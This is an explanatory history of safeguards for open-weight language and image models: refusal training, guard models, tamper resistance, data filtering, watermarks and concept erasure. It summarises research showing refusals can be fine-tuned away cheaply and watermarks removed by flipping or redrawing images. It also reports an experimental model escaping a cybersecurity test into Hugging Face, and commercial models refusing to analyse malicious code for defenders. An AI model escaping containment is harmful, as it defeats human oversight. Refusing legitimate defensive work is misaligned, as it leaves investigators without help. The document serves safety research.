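A company that hosts a language model can read requests, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts and patch the model quickly. These measures depend very little on how the model works, so a company can reuse them from one closed model to the next. They don't work on downloaded copies, which nobody can recall. The only remaining safeguards are the licence and whatever the developer trained into the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that licences are hard to enforce, citing allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

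Central control can also hinder defenders. Hall describes one case in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

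Downloadable weights also change what counts as a successful safeguard. Casper and colleagues write that someone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make removing them take a lot of work. Researchers usually measure that work in fine-tuning steps, each of which is a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps is better than one that lasts 100.

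### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. LLaMA was a base model, trained only to continue text, and Meta had not taught it to refuse anything, so the main safeguard was the application process. A week later, on 3 March, someone bypassed it by posting a download link on the message board 4chan. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a group at Stanford had turned it into an instruction-following assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600.

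The leak is a reasonable date from which to measure the lag, though not the only one. Weaker language models had been public for years. OpenAI, for example, released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, at the end of a staged release. Measuring from that date would add 40 months to every lag in this history.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, this time publishing the weights deliberately, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, using examples of safe answers and human ratings. Meta did little to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data, partly so that developers could use the model for tasks such as recognising hate speech.

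Llama 2 had no lag by the default-use measure, and neither did Stable Diffusion, which shipped with an image filter. Llama 2's refusals looked harder to remove than that filter because they were part of the weights, so deleting a few lines of code would not remove them.

In early October 2023, less than three months after Meta released Llama 2, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of further training removed most refusals from a Llama 2 chat model and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the refusals, so a developer could weaken them by accident. Later that month, Simon Lermen and colleagues got the largest Llama 2 chat model to refuse only about 1% of harmful test requests, for under $200. OpenAI could respond by screening customers' training data or closing the service, but Meta had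 no such control over the copies of Llama 2 already in circulation.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on filtering training data, quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's remaining abilities, and a little more fine-tuning removes it. If that is right, users could have undone refusal training in open weights however carefully Meta had done it.

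### A guard model and a shared test

Meta's next safeguard was Llama Guard, a separate model published on 7 December 2023. Meta built it by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model on about 14,000 labelled examples to classify conversations. It takes an instruction, a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, and the conversation to check. It then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that apply. Developers can also use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score and choose how cautious to be.

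A developer can run Llama Guard on the user's request and again on the main model's reply. The categories of content it checks for are part of its input text, so the developer can rewrite them for a different policy without retraining. It may be less accurate if the new policy differs greatly from the original six categories, which included violence, sexual content and criminal planning. Meta reported that Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public test sets.

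OpenAI had offered developers a moderation service since 2022, but ran it itself. Llama Guard gave people who hosted their own models a comparable tool they could run themselves, nine months after the original LLaMA weights leaked and five months after Llama 2 was released. It reads only text, so it works with any language model. But like Stable Diffusion's image filter, it protects only those who choose to run it.

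Researchers also had trouble comparing safeguards, because each paper tended to use its own attacks and its own definition of success. In February 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, a shared benchmark with 510 harmful behaviours and a standard classifier for detecting whether a model has complied with a request. In the first large comparison, the team tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were not reliably harder to break.

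HarmBench made claims about refusals easier to check, but it mainly tested attacks made through the model's input. It did not answer the question that the October 2023 results had raised, because a model that did well on HarmBench could still lose its refusals after a few hours of fine-tuning.

### TAR and training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards hard to remove by fine-tuning. The best-known early method is TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published on 1 August 2024, 17 months after the LLaMA leak. TAR was the first to report resistance to a wide range of fine-tuning attacks on a modern chat model, but a broader definition of tamper-resistant training would include earlier work. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models in late 2022 and tried the idea on a small language model, and Domenic Rosati and colleagues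 published a defence for Llama 2 in May 2024.

TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or an edit that scrambles the model's processing of a dangerous subject. It then repeats two nested loops. In the inner loop, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for a number of steps, as an attacker would. It then measures how much of the forbidden ability has come back. In the outer loop, it changes the original model so that the same attack would recover less. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the training objective is

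$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when attacked copies of the model, averaged over many kinds of attack, still do badly on the forbidden subject. The second is low when the original model still handles harmless text well. Without the second term, training could lower the first by ruining the model. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

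An exact solution would have to trace how each original weight affects the result of every step of the attack, which takes far too much memory for a large model. TAR approximates this by working out which change would help at the attacked weights $a(\theta)$ and applying it to the original weights $\theta$.

The choice of $L_{\text{tamper}}$ also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximizing the attacker's error protected the model only at the start of an attack, after which the error fell quickly. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be uncertain, spreading its predictions across many possible next words. This kept the attacker's error high for much longer.

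The paper reported that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. But the simulated attacks in the inner loop can cover only a sample of what a real attacker might try, and Casper and colleagues observe that TAR and similar methods train against a narrow class of attacks. The inner loop also takes a lot of compute, because each improvement to the model requires a simulated attack first. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it was compute-intensive and delicate. They cite two outside evaluations that found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated skills. The first appeared in December 2024, four months after TAR. TAR was therefore a first method, but at that point the field still had none that had held up in independent tests.

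### Deep Ignorance and filtering before training

If later training cannot reliably suppress a model's knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialist material.

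The filter has two stages, because checking hundreds of millions of documents with a neural network would waste computation. The first stage searches each document for words on a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 specialist papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two listed words and go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, which labels the text as either about the unwanted subject or ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

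O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with models trained on strongly and weakly filtered data. The strong filter discarded every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the final phase. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded about half as much.

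The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also built a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance.

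The largest difference was in resistance to tampering. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful subjects. A more effective attack, direct manipulation of the filtered models' internal activity, raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the stricter test. The team suspects that this attack taught the models tricks for multiple choice more than biology.

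The filtered models showed no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or 53 academic subjects outside biology. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the filters removed many harmless documents and might have had effects that standard benchmarks miss. The models were also small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A developer of a leading model would risk a much larger training run, and Casper and colleagues note that a filter's faults may become apparent only when training ends.

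It is hard to say how much protection 10,000 steps provides. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more for little extra money. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to obtain. They point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should need more expertise. But they did not test how much of that material an attacker would need.

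Filtering the training data, however carefully, also does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, and a model connected to a search engine could find such a passage itself. Models with circuit breaking failed to use the passage even when it contained the answer. Filtering plus circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

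How much this matters in practice is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so it may add little. However, an expert searches better than a novice, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The team also trained the models on false information about biological threats, because they thought a wrong belief might be harder to overwrite than missing knowledge. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on that subject. The false documents still contained a lot of biology, which may have helped the models guess.

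Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works less well against toxic language because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can catch. The version OpenAI tried on gpt-oss in its worst-case tests was ineffective even for technical material. The 2026 list of open problems views filtering favourably, but its first two authors, Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, also led *Deep Ignorance*, so its assessment is not independent.

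### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

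Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The new model is K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. It removed that material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

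Moonshot then ran its in-house test of how well a model can exploit real, recently disclosed security flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

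The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training still raised the score by 48 points, compared with the 57 it would have added without the filter, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. The released model is therefore a far more capable hacking tool than K3, even though the safeguard worked more or less as intended.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may appear. Moonshot filtered only the later stages, so K3.1 Pro started from a model already trained on whatever security material was in K3's original data, while the *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the text that was filtered out. Security is also harder to isolate, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. The two scores cannot show which of these explanations matters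 more. They also measure only the model as released, not how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report, Moonshot did not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and it argued that open models also help organisations to inspect their own software. It said K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. The filter therefore only had to keep the model's score below a limit that rises as closed models improve, and a score of 81% could meet that standard. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check the comparison because it was made on an internal test. Still, few developers have published any figures for the same model with and without a filter, and O'Brien and colleagues had complained in 2025 that companies did not say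 precisely what they filtered or how well it worked.

### The dates together

| Safeguard or test | Date | Months after LLaMA leak | Months after Llama 2 | Part of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (Llama 2 chat) | July 2023 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 9 | 5 | No |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | 11 | 7 | Not a safeguard |
| TAR | August 2024 | 17 | 13 | Yes |
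| Deep Ignorance | August 2025 | 29 | 25 | Yes |
| Late-stage filtering (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | October 2026 | 43 | 39 | Yes |

The quick responses used methods that developers already had. Refusal training and moderation filters existed for closed models, and Meta adapted them within months. Tamper resistance took more than a year because it had hardly any precedent, since nobody outside the company could tamper with a model on a closed server. Diffusion models show the same pattern, with a filter on the first day and a weight edit seven months later.

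The lag is longer still for safeguards that survive determined outside testing. Casper and colleagues report that defenders often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best methods applied after training last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. They know of no exception. More than three years after the leak, no method of this type had been shown to survive such testing.

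### The tools still missing

Casper and colleagues' list, published in August 2026, sets out 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which follow directly from the history above. Developers have no way to remove knowledge from a finished model so that it stays removed after serious fine-tuning, and the methods that last longest tend to damage general knowledge and fluency. They also have no tamper-resistant defence against a model that looks up what it has not learned. It is still unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, will need stricter data filters, or whether they could piece together a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless.

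Testing is also underdeveloped. Most evaluations of tampering use fine-tuning, but people also compress models, merge them or train new ones on their output, and any of these can weaken a safeguard. Researchers do not agree on whether to measure an attack in steps, tokens, computing time or effort, so claims of resistance in different papers may not be comparable. Toolkits such as TamperBench have begun to standardise testing, but Casper and colleagues found none that covered the full range of attacks.

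A third gap concerns what happens after release. A researcher who finds a harmful model online may want to know which public model it came from. Programs can compare two sets of weights, but mapping a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods work poorly on models made by merging several others. Watermarks in the weights could help, but ordinary changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current ones undetectable. Cryptographic proof that a developer left certain data out of training would be especially useful for filtering, but it currently takes too much computation for a large training run.

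Some proposed tools would give developers an option between a closed server and a full release. In a split deployment, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps a few layers on its server. The developer can then watch how people use the model before deciding whether to publish the rest. The constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, though nobody yet knows how large it must be to prevent this. Running a fully encrypted model on users' machines would avoid that problem, but existing systems handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the smallest LLaMA.

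Developers' technical reports suggest that few of these tools are routinely used. Casper and colleagues read the reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberate tampering, and none of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training or any means of tracing copies. Companies may do more than they report, but Casper and colleagues also see little commercial reason for them to do this work, because it is expensive, may well fail, and at best produces a safeguard that a determined user can eventually remove.

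## Release histories: autoregressive image models

Autoregressive image models work much like language models, so safety researchers could borrow from earlier work on text. But the first watermarks and erasure methods designed for these models appeared only between March and September 2025, about a year after capable open versions came out and more than four years after OpenAI announced the original DALL-E.

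### Which release counts

DALL-E, announced on 5 January 2021, generated images from text prompts by predicting image tokens. OpenAI published only the part that converts images into tokens and back, so few people could use the model. DALL-E mini, an independent imitation with public weights, followed later that year and went viral in 2022, but it smeared faces, and few people would have mistaken its images for photographs. OpenAI switched to diffusion for DALL-E 2 in April 2022.

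Autoregressive models became serious competitors again in 2024.

| Model | Release | How it predicts | Public weights | Text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 | Token by token | No | Yes |
| VAR | April 2024 | Next-scale | Yes | No |
| LlamaGen | June 2024 | Token by token | Yes | Yes |
| Infinity | December 2024 | Next-scale, in bits | Smaller versions | Yes |
| Aurora (xAI) | December 2024 | Token by token | No | Yes |
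| Janus-Pro (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | Token by token | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Autoregressive, few details published | No | Yes |

VAR, the next-scale model by Tian and colleagues, could generate images only of things in a fixed list of categories, such as breeds of dog. LlamaGen was the first of the new open models in the table to accept prompts. Aurora launched directly in the chatbot Grok. People later misused Grok's image editing to undress real people in photographs. GPT-4o reached by far the largest audience. OpenAI said more than 130 million people made over 700 million images with it in the first week.

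June 2024 is therefore a sensible date from which to measure the lag for open-weight models, and March 2025 for mass use. Starting from DALL-E would add more than three years in which hardly anyone had a capable autoregressive image model to misuse.

### Safeguards that carried over

Some protections did not have to be redesigned for autoregressive models. OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to GPT-4o's images from the first day and filtered both prompts and finished images, so the lag to default use was zero, as it had been for Stable Diffusion.

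In June 2024, Meta published the weights of Chameleon, which could generate both text and images, but disabled image generation as a safeguard. Within a month, outside developers had restored it and released the result as Anole.

Watermarks that alter the pixels of a finished image also work on images from any kind of model. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) applied four existing watermarks of this type to autoregressive images and could detect each in essentially every unedited picture. The most versatile, TrustMark, remained detectable in about 75% of images after rotation, flipping or cropping, but in only 40% to 64% after a diffusion model had redrawn the picture, an edit that removes many watermarks. The new methods of 2025 therefore addressed a narrower need than watermarking in general. They were meant to provide a mark that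 comes from the generation process itself, survives redrawing, and has a false-alarm rate that the owner can calculate.

### Counting green tokens

Most of the new watermarks adapt the green-and-red-list method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published for text in January 2023. A secret key determines which tokens are green, and the watermark adds a small bonus, $\delta$, to the model's score for each green token. The model can still choose a red token if its score is much higher, so the watermark reduces image quality only slightly.

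Jovanović and colleagues made a quarter of the tokens green and set the bonus $\delta$ to 2. Where all tokens are equally likely, this bonus multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 7.4, which raises the probability from 25% to 71%. The effect is smaller where one token is much more likely than the rest, so the green share of the whole image is below 71%.

To count the green tokens in an image, the owner needs only the encoder, the codebook and the key, not the model that generated it. If $n$ is the number of tokens counted, $\gamma$ the green share of the codebook and $S$ the number of green tokens found, the probability that an unmarked image would contain at least that many is

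$$p = \sum_{k=S}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,\gamma^k (1-\gamma)^{n-k}.$$

This is the p-value, and a small one means chance is a poor explanation for the number of green tokens. The formula treats tokens as independent, so Jovanović and colleagues count each repeated combination only once.

If an image has 256 tokens with no repeats, and a fixed green list contains a quarter of the codebook, about 64 of the tokens should be green without a watermark. If the watermark raised this to 128, an owner with the original tokens would get a p-value of about $10^{-17}$, which is overwhelming evidence.

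But the owner has only the picture, and many tokens change when they are converted to pixels and back. Jovanović and colleagues recovered 66% of the tokens on average from 1,000 images, compared with 99.5% from 1,000 passages written by a Llama model. Developers train an image tokeniser to preserve a picture that is converted into tokens and back, but not to preserve tokens through the reverse process.

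Editing the image makes the problem worse. The next table applies the team's measured recovery rates to the hypothetical image, assuming that a changed token is green a quarter of the time.

| What happened to the image | Tokens recovered | Expected green tokens | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoded without edits | 66% | 106 | 0.000000007 |
| Heavily compressed | 31% | 84 | 0.003 |
| Flipped left to right | 1% | 65 | 0.47 |

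Flipping the image destroys the evidence of a watermark, though a person would barely notice the change. The compressed image still has more than the 81 green tokens needed to pass a test that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked images. It would fall short of the 109 needed to meet the one-in-a-billion standard that Fernandez and colleagues used for Stable Signature, and even the unedited image would narrowly miss that. Most of the 2025 papers report detection at the 1% level, which is convenient for comparing methods but far too loose for a platform that checks millions of real photographs.

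### Recovering the watermark

Jovanović and colleagues dealt with the changed tokens by retraining the decoder together with a copy of the encoder, so that the copy would recover more of the original tokens. They used the copy only for detection and left the codebook and the original encoder unchanged, because changing either could have harmed the image model. The retraining took between half an hour and two and a half hours on 8 or 16 graphics processors.

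Retraining did not help with flips and rotations, so the team added a second, pixel-based watermark with a different message in each quarter of the image. The positions of the messages show how someone has rotated, flipped or cropped the image, and a program can undo the change before counting tokens. In one example, a flip raised the p-value from $5 \times 10^{-38}$ to 0.66, and undoing the flip restored the original value.

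Another approach makes errors matter less. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models*, observed that when a token changes, it usually becomes a similar one. They sorted the codebook into 100 or 200 clusters of similar tokens and used the secret key to choose which cluster to favour at each step. If a token changes into another in the same cluster, the detector still counts it as a match. The method also leaves the model's choices unchanged on average over all possible keys, so it should not bias the pictures as a whole.

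With 200 clusters, the clustering method detected 99% of watermarked images from Emu3 on each of four sets of prompts, with 1% false alarms. A much simpler method with one fixed green list detected 98% to 99% when its bonus was large. The main advantage of clustering is therefore that it avoids distorting the model's choices.

*Training-Free Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces IndexMark, which changes tokens after the model has chosen them. IndexMark pairs each codebook entry with a similar one and labels one of each pair green and the other red. It then swaps red tokens for their green partners, starting where the model had the least preference between the two. About half the tokens in an unmarked image are green, compared with almost all in a fully marked one. Embedding the watermark requires no training, but the team trained a new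 encoder to make detection more precise.

Cropping shifts the grid on which the encoder divides the picture into patches, so IndexMark's detector tries every possible alignment (64 for patches of 8 by 8 pixels) and accepts the image if any attempt succeeds. Tong and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy on cropped images from LlamaGen, but repeated attempts also give an unmarked image more chances to pass. At their threshold, an unmarked image has a 0.05% chance of passing a single attempt, and 64 attempts could raise that to about 3%, so an owner would need a stricter threshold.

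### Next-scale models need their own tools

In a next-scale model, an error in an early, coarse grid changes what the later grids have to add, which makes tokens harder to recover. Recovery is extremely difficult in Infinity. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with more than four billion possible codebook entries and recovered only 2.4% of the tokens from a finished image, so a detector for a token watermark would have almost no correct tokens to count.

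However, Infinity builds each token from 32 bits, and 77% of those bits survived. Kerner and colleagues therefore applied the green list to bits instead of tokens. They divided short sequences of bits into green and red, and nudged the model to complete a green sequence whenever its next bit could do so. About half the sequences in an unmarked image are green, compared with 57.6% in the marked images. The shift is small, but an image contains so many bits that the detector found the mark in every unedited picture. Image quality did not suffer at this strength.

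*Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing* (Hui, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested one design on both types of model. The design chooses one of 32 fixed green lists for each image, whereas many text watermarks derive a new list from the preceding token. With those watermarks, changing one token also gives the detector the wrong list for the next. A fixed list also suits models that generate tokens in random order.

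For VAR, Hui and colleagues marked only the finest grid, which holds most of the small detail. After the strongest of three redrawing tests, the detector found the mark in only 1% of images from VAR, compared with 76% of those from RAR, a token-by-token model. Hui and colleagues explain that redrawing keeps the overall scene but replaces the fine detail where VAR's mark sits.

*Safe-VAR* (March 2025) is the earliest tool in this history and the most specialised. It chooses which of VAR's grids to watermark according to how complex the image and the watermark are. Tong and colleagues point out that it works only on models like VAR and needs more than 200,000 images for training.

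### How well the marks survive

The most informative comparison is between two of the watermarks, which one laboratory published in the same month. When the researchers added the same amount of random noise to images, they could still detect the bit watermark for Infinity 99.6% of the time. They could detect the token watermark by Meintz and colleagues in 45% to 51% of images from VAR and 14% to 19% of those from RAR. Infinity's images are also much larger, which gives the detector more to count.

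In a redrawing test, Meintz and colleagues' watermark remained detectable in only 4% to 18% of images, which contradicts their description of it as robust to every edit they tried. It also failed to carry over between architectures. When they trained a RAR model on marked images from VAR, or the reverse, detection in the new model's output was no better than chance.

The bit watermark is also weak against geometric edits. It withstood rotations of up to 20 degrees almost perfectly, but survived only 20% of the time when the angle could be anything up to 180 degrees. Kerner and colleagues suggest straightening images before testing them for the watermark. This is practical in the setting they designed it for, where a company wants to keep its own output out of its training data.

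On one model, the basic watermark by Jovanović and colleagues was detectable in 26% of images after changes such as blur, noise and compression, and in 1% after geometric edits. Their additions raised these figures to 83% and 82%. The 83% would have been 92% without the second watermark, which sometimes leads the program to "correct" a rotation that never happened. Combining geometric edits with deliberate removal still defeats the system.

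If a model's weights are open, people who run their own copy can leave out any of these token and bit watermarks, just as they can leave out Tree-Ring.

*Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later watermark meant to work on new kinds of model without being redesigned. The method divides the image into patches and secretly assigns each one a brightness threshold and a direction, above or below. While the model generates the image, the program steers each patch towards its assigned side of the threshold. An unmarked image should match about half the pattern, so the owner can calculate a p-value in the same way as for green tokens. Detection uses only the brightness of the finished image, so it doesn't require recovering tokens or reversing a diffusion process.

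Xu and colleagues tested the watermarking method Luminark on nine diffusion, autoregressive and hybrid models. Luminark inserts its watermark using guidance, a technique for steering a model at each generation step, which all nine models support. A future kind of model without guidance or an equivalent would need a different way to insert the watermark, but the detector could stay the same.

### Erasing a concept with pairs of prompts

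Fan and colleagues brought concept erasure to autoregressive models in June 2025 with EAR. The method starts from the same idea as ESD, a 2023 method for diffusion models, but replaces ESD's empty prompt with a version of the original prompt that leaves out the concept being erased. To erase churches, for example, a prompt for a church in a valley might become one for the valley alone.

A frozen copy of the model processes both prompts, and a trainable copy processes only the one that names the concept. With $h$ for the internal values from which the model predicts its image tokens, the ideal target is

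$$h_{\text{new}}(\text{concept}) \;\leftarrow\; h(\text{twin}) - \eta\,\big[h(\text{concept}) - h(\text{twin})\big].$$

The new model should respond to the concept as the old one responded to the twin, with a further push away from the concept. Applying this target to one token at a time damaged the images, because most tokens in a picture have nothing to do with the concept. EAR adds up the error over a window of neighbouring tokens before adjusting the weights, and ignores any window whose error is below a threshold. Training takes only 50 steps and changes five layers of the model.

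The user has to prepare more than with ESD, which needs only the concept's name. Fan and colleagues asked six language models to write prompt pairs, generated images from them, and used a classifier to discard pairs in which the concept was missing from the original or still present in the twin. The user also has to choose the window length, which worked best at 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

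The team tested EAR on Janus-Pro. Image quality is measured here by the Fréchet inception distance, on which lower is better.

| Erased concept | Images showing it before | After | Image-quality score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 58% | 25% | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.4 | 32.3 |

EAR erased churches well, which ESD had not managed on Stable Diffusion. It was less effective on nudity, which the edited model still produced for 382 of 1,539 prompts, down from 888. The edit also doubled the model's quality score, on which higher is worse. Fan and colleagues call this loss of quality moderate, but it seems larger than that.

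Janus-Pro produced nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, for many unfamiliar prompts, both before and after erasure. Some prompts may therefore have produced no nudity only because the model did not understand them.

### Erasing a concept with pairs of images

*VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, September 2025) instead used pictures to teach the image model. The model first generates images that contain the unwanted concept. A second model, which can read images, describes everything in each picture, identifies the unwanted parts and writes a new caption without them. The image model then draws that caption. This produces pairs of pictures that should differ mainly in the concept, such as a Van Gogh portrait and an ordinary portrait.

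Training uses direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models that makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. With $y^+$ for the tokens of the safe image, $y^-$ for those of the unsafe one, $|y|$ for the number of tokens and $x'$ for the prompt, the program minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x')} - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x')}\right).$$

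Each fraction inside a logarithm compares the model in training, $p_\theta$, with a frozen original, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Han and colleagues made two changes to the standard technique. They divide by the number of tokens, because training collapsed when they only added up the values for all the tokens in an image. They also drop words from the prompt at random, so that the model has to learn from the difference between the pictures, which makes synonyms less likely to bring the concept back.

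VCE does not require hand-made prompt pairs, but the user needs a capable captioning model and must generate examples of the unwanted images. This second requirement rules out using VCE for material that is illegal to produce.

On the I2P prompts, VCE reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in LlamaGen's images from 269 to 46. A method adapted from diffusion models reduced it to 47 but failed to remove ordinary objects. VCE removed objects better, but its side effects depended on which object it erased. A classifier still recognised the other four classes 97% of the time after VCE erased cars, the only class that wasn't an animal, but 62% of the time after it erased horses.

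These results cannot show whether VCE is better than EAR, because the two teams used different models, prompts and ways of counting. Both teams tested mainly on fixed sets of prompts, as Gandikota and colleagues had done with ESD, so it remained unknown how well these first methods would resist a determined attacker. Unusually, VCE also works on a diffusion model. When Han and colleagues applied it to FLUX.1 [dev], it cut detections from 605 to 190, slightly better than EraseAnything's 199. VCE learns from finished pictures, so it may depend less on how the model makes them.

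### Six claims to be first

Several of these papers state that no earlier method existed. The dates support only some of the claims.

| Source | Date | Claim | Does it fit the dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe-VAR* | March 2025 | First watermark designed for VAR models | Yes |
| Hui and colleagues | 3 June 2025 | First study of watermarking for autoregressive image generation | No: Safe-VAR and IndexMark came earlier |
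| Jovanović and colleagues | June 2025 | No earlier watermark at the level of tokens | No: IndexMark swapped tokens in May |
| Meintz and colleagues | June 2025 | First watermark designed for autoregressive image models | No: Safe-VAR and IndexMark came earlier |
| Fan and colleagues | June 2025 | First systematic erasure method for autoregressive image models | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | September 2025 | First to explore erasure in next-token models | No: EAR came three months earlier |

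Tong and colleagues were more careful, claiming only to have made the first training-free watermark and discussing Safe-VAR as concurrent work. Han and colleagues did not cite EAR, even though they named Janus-Pro, the model EAR was built for, as a leading example of the type.

A paper takes months to prepare, so teams that started at about the same time could each have believed in good faith that no one else was working on the idea. A major machine-learning conference had a submission deadline in May 2025, which probably explains part of the cluster in June. The overlap shows that many groups could develop the idea once good open models existed. It also means a history based on the papers' own claims would date the first watermark up to three months too late.

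### The dates together

| Safeguard | Date | Months after DALL-E | Months after the first recent open model of its type | Months after GPT-4o images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-VAR | March 2025 | 50 | 11 (VAR) | 0 |
| IndexMark | May 2025 | 52 | 11 (LlamaGen) | 2 |
| BitMark | June 2025 | 53 | 14 (VAR) | 3 |
| EAR | June 2025 | 53 | 12 (LlamaGen) | 3 |
| VCE | September 2025 | 56 | 15 (LlamaGen) | 6 |
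| VARE, an erasure method for next-scale models | September 2025 | 56 | 17 (VAR) | 6 |

The first dedicated detectors, D³QE and PRADA, followed in autumn 2025, and another erasure method, Obliviate, in June 2026.

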